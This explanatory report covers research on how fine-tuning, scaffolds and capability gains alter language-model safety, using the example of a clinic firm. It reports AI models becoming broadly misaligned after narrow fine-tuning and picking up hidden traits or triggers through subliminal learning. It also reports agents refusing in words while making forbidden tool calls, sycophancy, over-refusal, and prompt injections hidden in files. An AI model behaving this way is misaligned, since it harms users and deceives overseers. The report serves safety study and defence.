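Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced different results about how many models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in both of two runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and vulnerability. The two newest models they tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and Qwen3.8 hardly changed. This might be a sign of progress, but they suspect their adapters reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect, and they trained each combination only once.

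Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data, because insecure code is a fairly weak cause of misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time. Training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports produced rates between 18 and 39 per cent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports more than 40 per cent in OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 0 to 41 per cent. Using a small downloadable model therefore doesn't protect a developer. The clinic firm's replies to patients are also similar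 to medical advice, one of the kinds of data with a stronger effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. In five of the seven runs where open-weight models became misaligned, they found an earlier saved copy that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had earlier concluded that early stopping would not be a simple fix, because the Qwen model they tracked kept getting better at the task after the misalignment appeared. Even if Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a firm would have to suspect the problem already, because their method requires testing each saved copy for misalignment. They also located the safe point by comparing each model with a matching model trained on secure code, which a firm unaware of the flaws in its data would not have. For GPT-4o, where they had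 no saved copies, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance. A customer of a fine-tuning service could try that if the service lets customers change the learning rate.

### Realistic business data

Most of these experiments trained models on thousands of answers that were written by a language model and were all wrong in the same way. Real business data is rarely like that, and none of these studies estimates how often training on it causes emergent misalignment.

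The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text that people had written. They saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They then mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only once 75 per cent of the code was incorrect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports problems at a lower proportion, with GPT-4o clearly less safe and less accurate when 10 per cent of the data was incorrect.

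Doctors wrote the clinic firm's notes, and it's unlikely that a tenth of them contain harmful errors, so on this evidence the firm's risk looks fairly low. A firm that trained on model-drafted examples without checking them would have more reason to worry.

Correct data can cause problems too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained only on examples that were appropriate in their own setting. The models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was not appropriate. Misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent on privacy tests, and from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent on gender equality tests. The researchers matched each test to the training data, so these are not rates for conversation in general. The clinic firm could face a similar problem. Its model might learn to set out a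 patient's diagnosis in full, which is right in a note to the doctor but wrong in a reply to the patient's employer. Checking the notes one by one would not catch this, because each note is appropriate in its own setting.

### Subliminal learning

In that case, someone reading the data might guess what could go wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where reading the data doesn't help, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest, and the student acquired the trait.

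Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits. They told a Qwen model to love a particular politician and collected 10,000 of its number sequences. When the politician was Donald Trump, a student trained on these sequences named him in about 78 per cent of its answers to neutral questions, against 0.06 per cent for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's sequences. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

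Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs change with the weights. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error, its first small step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of that step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. The theorem applies only when the two models share their starting weights, and it covers only one small step.

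The effect is fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found none in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, the effect was strongest with low-rank adapters of intermediate size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks can pass to a student model in this way, though only with the right set-up.

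The clinic firm's doctors wrote its notes, so it has no teacher model to worry about. That would change if the firm downloaded someone else's modified version of its chosen model and used it to generate extra, fictional consultations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds weaker transfer between different models, so generating the consultations with a model from another family would probably be safer.

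A firm with the weights can also look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher model write several datasets on different tasks, then fine-tune the same original model separately on each. The skills differ between the resulting weight changes, but the trait should be much the same in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary, the direction S⁻¹Δ̄ emphasises whatever stays constant. Exaggerating that direction made their Qwen models bring up the hidden favourite animal in unrelated conversations. The calculation always produces some direction, so a person has to judge whether it means anything.

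### Warning signs in the activations

In the OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for signs of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They mainly used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of, in this case, 2.1 million. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much more active they were, on average, in the fine-tuned models. They then added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. For the most promising features, they also checked that subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the misbehaviour.

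Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason why the change is so broad. Becoming generally misaligned fits the training data better and is more stable than learning to give only the narrow bad advice, which a model can do if training also penalises it for departing from the original model's outputs.

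Among the models that OpenAI's researchers examined, the rise in the toxic-persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The feature also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although those models scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. It therefore gave a warning at a lower share of bad data than the test did, but not earlier in training. Given the score of 0 per cent, the warning could have been a false alarm. But Dubiński and colleagues later found misaligned answers in models trained on a mix with just 5 per cent insecure code, when the prompt asked for a code format. The two studies used different data mixes, so the later finding doesn't confirm the warning, but it makes the warning more credible.

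Reversing the effect took very little training. Training on 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and training on 120 examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after longer retraining. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. When Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned GPT-4o models 10,000 examples of good conversation, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned when the prompt had the code cue, about ten times the rate without it. A firm that sampled 100 answers with the cue would have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

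OpenAI could run the activation check because it holds GPT-4o's weights and had trained the autoencoder. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service could not run the check and would have to rely on whatever audits OpenAI runs. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues design safeguards that fine-tuning providers could apply during training, partly because the danger can be hard to see in the customer's data.

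A firm with an open-weight model can record the activations of the original and modified versions, but it also needs an autoencoder for that model or a ready-made direction for misalignment, like the one Soligo and colleagues isolated. Building either requires a specialist, but using one is much easier. In OpenAI's study, the change in activity on a single prompt was enough to tell misaligned models from aligned ones. If an upstream developer published the tool along with the weights, a small firm could therefore run the check in minutes.

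## Putting a model inside an agent program changes its safety scores

A firm can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by building a scaffold around it. If the clinic firm did only this, it might assume that the upstream developer's safety results still applied, because the developer had tested the same model. Developers publish many of these results in a model card, which describes the model and lists its scores on standard tests. Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the vast majority of these tests send a prompt straight to the model and score the reply. Leading developers use scaffolds to test for dangerous capabilities, but not for routine tests of qualities such as bias and truthfulness.

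### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras tested six models that were leading in February 2026 on four benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ has questions about short passages that could lead a model to rely on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA has questions to which many people believe a false answer. In the sycophancy benchmark, a person states their views and then asks for an opinion, and the score counts answers that don't simply side with that person. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that look risky but are harmless.

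In the direct condition, the model answered each item in a single call. The three scaffolds worked as follows:

- **ReAct.** The model writes a thought, takes an action such as calling a tool, reads the result and repeats, up to five times. The only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the prompt itself, and the model used them in about a quarter of runs. The results may therefore not hold for agents that search the web or edit records.
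- **Multi-agent.** The model drafts an answer. A second copy, with different instructions, checks the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** One call splits the task into sub-questions. Separate "worker" calls each answer one sub-question without seeing the original. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and decides.

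The clinic firm plans to have one model call draft a note and another check it, which resembles the multi-agent scaffold. If the firm split long consultations into parts and summarised each one separately, it would be using a form of map-reduce.

By the benchmark's scoring, models answered safely 75.9 per cent of the time in the direct condition, 75.1 per cent in ReAct, 75.0 per cent in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent in map-reduce. The 7.3-point fall in map-reduce is about one extra failure in every 14 items. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct condition, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating them as equivalent.

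These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives each model's direct score on all the benchmarks, the change in points under each scaffold, and the change under map-reduce on the sycophancy items alone.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
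| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the same sycophancy items, Opus's score fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. The average across models barely changed. Gringras discarded Gemini's sycophancy answers after finding that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

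The 7.3-point figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce cut the TruthfulQA score from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent, but raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. That gain was mixed, because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37 per cent, down from 57), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83 per cent, down from 94).

The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect also hides a trade-off. On BBQ questions that the passage does answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. A follow-up experiment suggests that the checker's instructions were responsible. Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied only how aggressively the instructions told the model to look for bias. The most aggressive version lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, and models more often said that the answer couldn't be determined when it could. A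 clinic checker instructed to treat every claim as suspect might similarly remove a correct drug from a note.

### How the scaffold changed the test

Most of the map-reduce loss came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, so Gringras recorded what each call in the scaffold received. Of 150 tasks that entered the splitting step, 75 contained markers for answer options, such as "(A)". Those markers reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had never seen.

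Gringras then gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 items from the two benchmarks on five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers in the direct condition and 157 in map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost safe answers (91 per cent). DeepSeek recovered 66 per cent of its loss, Mistral 63 per cent, GPT-5.2 40 per cent and Llama 4 none. Gringras also told the workers in the restored version to take the options into account, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

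A small comparison with LangChain, a toolkit for building scaffolds, supports the same explanation. Its map-reduce program shows workers the original question. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 4 points in that program and 28 in the one Gringras had built. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the drop, since asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

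The restored-options experiment didn't cover sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, Gringras noticed that the splitting step copied the person's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions on 50 per cent of items with Opus and 26 per cent with Llama. Opus resisted the person's view 19 per cent of the time when this happened and 46 per cent of the time when it didn't. The copying might explain why the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, but this is only a correlation found after the fact, and the items with copying may simply have been harder.

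### Multiple-choice and open-ended tests

Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 items on five models to see how much question format matters. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers for the main sets. Gringras included MMLU, a general knowledge test, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
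| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The gaps range from about 5 to 20 points and have several plausible causes. A multiple-choice question includes the sycophantic answer as an option, while an open-ended question requires the model to write its own answer. For general knowledge, recognising the right answer is probably easier than recalling it. The scoring also differs, because a program extracts the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers while another AI model judges the open-ended ones.

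Gringras therefore treats the gap as an effect of measurement. The weights are the same in both versions, so the gap can't be evidence that the model itself has become more or less safe. The test format can still change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple-choice form, scoring 57 per cent against 42 for Opus, but Opus scored higher in open-ended form, with 75 per cent against 60.

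The format gap alone cannot explain the map-reduce loss. Models scored higher on open-ended BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, yet they scored lower when workers gave open-ended answers and a final call chose an option. The loss may come from that last step, or from other context that the splitting removed. Making several calls is not enough to cause it. When Gringras gave three workers the whole multiple-choice question and combined their answers, the total was 772 correct out of 1,100, the same as in the direct condition.

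Gringras calls the map-reduce loss "operationally real" but does not consider it clear evidence of weaker alignment. That seems fair, though the distinction matters less to the clinic firm than to the upstream developer. If the scaffold omits a patient's allergy from the call that drafts the advice, the patient gets bad advice however well aligned the model is.

The format of a harmful request can change what the model does as well as how a test scores it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, even when they usually refused the open-ended version of the same question. The instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause. *When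 Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models with questions whose options were all harmful, and some models that had refused the open-ended request picked an option.

Scaffolds often require answers in a fixed format. The clinic firm might use one model call to sort each patient's message into category A, B or C, and a model that would have refused in conversation might return one of the letters instead.

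### Harmful requests in chat and in agents

Gringras's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, and include a small set of unsafe requests. They don't test whether a scaffold makes a model more willing to help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. Other researchers have compared how the same model handles harmful tasks in chat and as an agent, but mostly on tasks that would do less severe harm.

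*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. In chat, the models refused between 73 and nearly 100 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the relevant tools and told the models to act, every model's refusal rate fell. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94 to 10 per cent, and the smallest was in Gemma-4-12B, from 94 to 78 per cent.

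The researchers added the parts of the agent set-up one at a time. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference while no tools were available. Showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even when they were instructed to reply in ordinary prose. This step accounted for 35 to 88 per cent of the final drop in refusals. The clinic firm could therefore weaken refusals just by connecting its booking and records tools.

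The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A direction in the activations that separated the two in chat also separated them fairly well when tools were present, scoring 0.76 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Cao and colleagues found something similar after harmless fine-tuning.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because Rodríguez and colleagues counted tool calls in one setting and used an AI judge in the other. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could.

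*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took only the harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often it made a forbidden tool call once tools were available. The rate ranged from 10 per cent for Command R7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Command R7B's rate was low partly because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. The agent versions of the requests also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

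Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced Gemma-3-27B's rate from 25 to 3 per cent, but reduced Mistral-7B's only from 25 to 23 per cent. A downstream developer therefore has to test whether such reminders work on its own model.

A firm that reads only the agent's replies could miss forbidden actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six of the leading models it tested sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Most of the scenarios used deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

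A model can be safer inside an agent program than in chat. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026), an attack that asks a model to reconstruct a harmful act succeeded against GPT-4o 58 per cent of the time in chat, but 20 per cent of the time when the request arrived in a simulated tool result.

### Reading an upstream model card

Gringras concludes that nobody should assume a model card's scores on these benchmarks apply to a scaffolded product. The evidence supports this, though it doesn't show that most scaffolds make models much less safe. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. But a firm can't tell from the card whether its own combination of model and scaffold will behave like Opus or like Llama.

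A single overall safety score would be little help. Gringras originally estimated the reliability of such a score at 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The revised paper gives 0.25, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be useless or quite good. The main result, that map-reduce lowers safety, is more robust. Opus 4.6 built most of the test program and was also one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6's results were excluded.

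Studies of other agent programs also find that safety depends on the combination of model and program. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in files and other material that agents handled during harmless tasks. With GLM-5.2 as the model, the attacks succeeded 55 per cent of the time in OpenClaw and 13 per cent in Nanobot, while the agent completed over 90 per cent of its tasks in both. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded about as often as those on GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, but almost three times as often in Nanobot. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that for coding agents, the choice of program matters more to the safety of stronger models than of weaker ones. *HarnessSafe* (2026) argues that a safety claim means little unless it names both the model and the program.

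The clinic firm is in a better position here than after fine-tuning, because it wrote the scaffold and can inspect all of it. It can log every call and check whether the patient's allergies and the firm's own safety instructions are included where they are relevant. It can also run the same test items on the model directly and through the scaffold. By the earlier formula, it would need about 130 items in each condition to detect a fall as large as Opus's on sycophancy. The firm should not count refusals by searching for key phrases, since Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five secondary findings.

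The firm can also make repairs without the model's weights. It can restore missing context, reword a checker's instructions or switch to another agent program. It can use ordinary code to block dangerous tool calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this, all six models leaked less personal data, though they attempted forbidden calls just as often. A simple version for the clinic firm would require a staff member to approve any call that changes a patient's record.

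## Finding out whether a modification has made a model more capable

The clinic firm modifies its model to make it better at something. Most such improvements are harmless, but some are not. For example, a firm that makes a model better at finding bugs in its customers' software has probably also made it better at finding bugs that an attacker could use. Tests of refusals, bias or truthfulness can miss such a gain, because a model can become more capable without behaving differently on those tests.

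### Measuring a gain in training compute

Gains are hard to compare because tests use different scales. Ten more points on a maths test may be a larger improvement than ten more on a general knowledge test, or a smaller one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert gains into a single unit: the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. A researcher calculates it in four steps:

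1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the modification.
3. Estimate C′, the compute it would take to train an unmodified model that scores p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Nobody trains a large model just to complete step 3, so researchers usually estimate C′ from models that already exist. If the scores of several unmodified models lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their training compute, the line gives the answer. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds b points and the modification adds d points. Then

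compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/b)

If training a model with ten times the compute raises its test score by 5 points and adding a scaffold raises it by 3.5, the scaffold's gain on that test is equivalent to training with about five times the compute (10^(3.5/5) ≈ 5).

Davidson and colleagues used results from the papers that had introduced each technique and ran no experiments of their own. In most cases they could calculate only a lower bound on the gain. For example, one paper had a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters write 100 answers to each school maths problem, and a second trained copy pick the most convincing one. This combination beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. For a later version of the same technique, they estimated the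 gain from a curve of scores against training compute. Training with 200 times the compute had added 20 points and the new technique added 8, so it was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, maths, dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
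| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Several reasoning tests | Over 9 | None | About 10 times |
| An agent program that tests and revises its own code | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | School maths | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training and selection for a code-writing model | Programming contests | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 times |

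Most of the techniques studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a technique that cost 0.1 per cent of that would have cost about $50,000, which many small firms could afford.

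The fivefold figure is probably too high for a firm that modifies a model today. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate when a paper allowed several for one test, and inventors tend to choose tests that suit their inventions. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another developer's models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation made no sense. Many upstream developers now train their models to reason at length, so a firm that instructs such a model to think step by step is asking for something it already does.

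The measure also doesn't work for every modification. A gain applies only to the test used to measure it. For example, the model with the calculator and search engine showed no significant improvement in translation, although it had a translation tool. If extra compute barely raises a test score, even a small improvement counts as an enormous gain. One maths estimate was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. Training compute is also a poorer guide to ability than it used to be. The research group Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, on training models to reason, and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

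The clinic firm could still make a rough estimate if its model belongs to an open-weight family that comes in several sizes. It would run the unmodified models through its own test and see which size its modified version matches. This requires no training, but the estimate covers only the skill the firm was already testing.

### Gains that do not come from the base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, group such improvements by source. Inference gains come from letting a model do more computation while it answers. Systems gains come from tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gains come from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

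A firm can produce an inference gain by changing a setting, without thinking of it as a modification. It might let the model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and keep the best. According to Goemans and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (words or word fragments). MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on a test of difficult science questions, a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute would need about 14 times as many tokens to match one of its scores (about 1.6 million instead of 111,000). Extra tokens stop helping past a certain point.

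Asset gains are the hardest to estimate from outside. A vaccine company might fine-tune a model on its unpublished experiments with a dangerous virus. Even if the upstream developer had tested the original model's knowledge of biology thoroughly, it could not have tested the model with those data. The upstream developer never had the clinic firm's notes either, but they contain little that would help anyone cause mass harm.

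Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cite Big Sleep as an example of a systems gain. Google's security researchers built this agent with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) describes how it found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, now long out of date. The scaffold gave it a code browser for looking up any part of SQLite's source code and a debugger for running the program and seeing what happened.

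The team gave the agent a recent change to the code and asked it to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed. The agent tested whether SQLite mishandled certain search conditions, but the test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent then searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new query, which crashed SQLite. It traced the crash to a function written to handle only column numbers of zero or more, although SQLite also uses −1 to refer to a row's identifier. It then wrote a one-line query that triggered this case. In a normal copy of SQLite, the same query could make the program write to the wrong part of its memory, which an attacker could probably exploit. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

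The debugger mattered because the agent could use it to find out when it was wrong. Without tools, the model might have guessed where the flaw was, but it could not have run SQLite to check. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a useful compute-equivalent gain for Big Sleep. Davidson and colleagues warn that the measure stops being meaningful when a model without the scaffold cannot attempt the task. Project Zero's account includes no run of Gemini without the tools, so it shows what the whole system could do but not how much each part contributed.

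The team also tried to find the bug by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one crashes it. The fuzzer had not found the bug after 150 hours of processor time. But the team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer designed for that program would probably do at least as well as the agent. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that Big Sleep had found another memory flaw in SQLite, which affected every version before 3.50.2. Google said it had caught the flaw before attackers could exploit it.

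Big Sleep is unusual. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompts are now so common that they don't change how risky the underlying model is. The clinic firm's product almost certainly belongs in this group. Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, since Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They agree that the base model remains important, but reply that better models and scaffolds let more people achieve dangerous results, even if the best possible result doesn't change.

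### Scaffolds written by other models

Security specialists designed Big Sleep. A small software company has no such specialists, but it may not need them for a well-defined task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds meant to improve a weaker model's answers.

The researchers used four sets of questions that test what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and want. BigToM covers characters who may or may not have seen something change. Hi-ToM covers nested beliefs, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is. MMToM-QA covers what a person believes or is trying to do, given a record of their actions at home, and MuMA-ToM has similar questions about several people at once. The researchers gave each strong model, the "builder", 195 of the 3,900 questions with their answers. The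 builder could write any program, try it on those questions and revise it, and it typically did so about five times. They then scored the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

In 57 of the 72 runs, the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.488 on its own, where 1 is perfect. Every scaffold raised its score, to an average of 0.763, a gain of 0.275. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised it to 0.912. For comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 on its own, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 with a scaffold designed by people. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by an average of 0.17 to 0.22.

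In the other 15 runs, the weaker model was Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 0.761. The table compares the two models using the same five builders.

| Questions | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
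| Average gain | | 0.262 | | 0.110 |

Scaffolding helps stronger models less, mainly because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini missed about 51 per cent of the available score and Gemini about 24 per cent, and the scaffolds removed roughly half of the errors in each case. A scaffold can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Gemini did worse with the scaffold in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, and GPT-5.4-mini in none. Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the gain and the room for improvement, but part of this correlation arises because they calculate both quantities from the same starting score.

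Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions without calling the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds that answered more questions this way scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, code answered essentially every question and scored 0.879, so the model contributed almost nothing. Such a scaffold exploits regular patterns in these questions, and there is no reason to expect it to help with anything else. The experiment therefore shows that a firm can get an effective scaffold for a narrow task without a specialist, as long as it has some examples with known answers. Qian and colleagues did not test whether models can do the same for cyberattacks or biology.

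### Product benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

A firm tests its product on the task customers buy it for. For example, a company that adapts a model to find bugs in its customers' code might collect 300 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, run the tool on the code from before the fixes, and count how many it finds. The company has all the materials, its engineers can recognise a right answer, and the test can run overnight.

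Finding out whether the same model could carry out a cyberattack takes far more work. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, which the institutes call a small and preliminary set.

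ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The early stages include making the program crash. Later stages include reading and writing its memory at will, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall but never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

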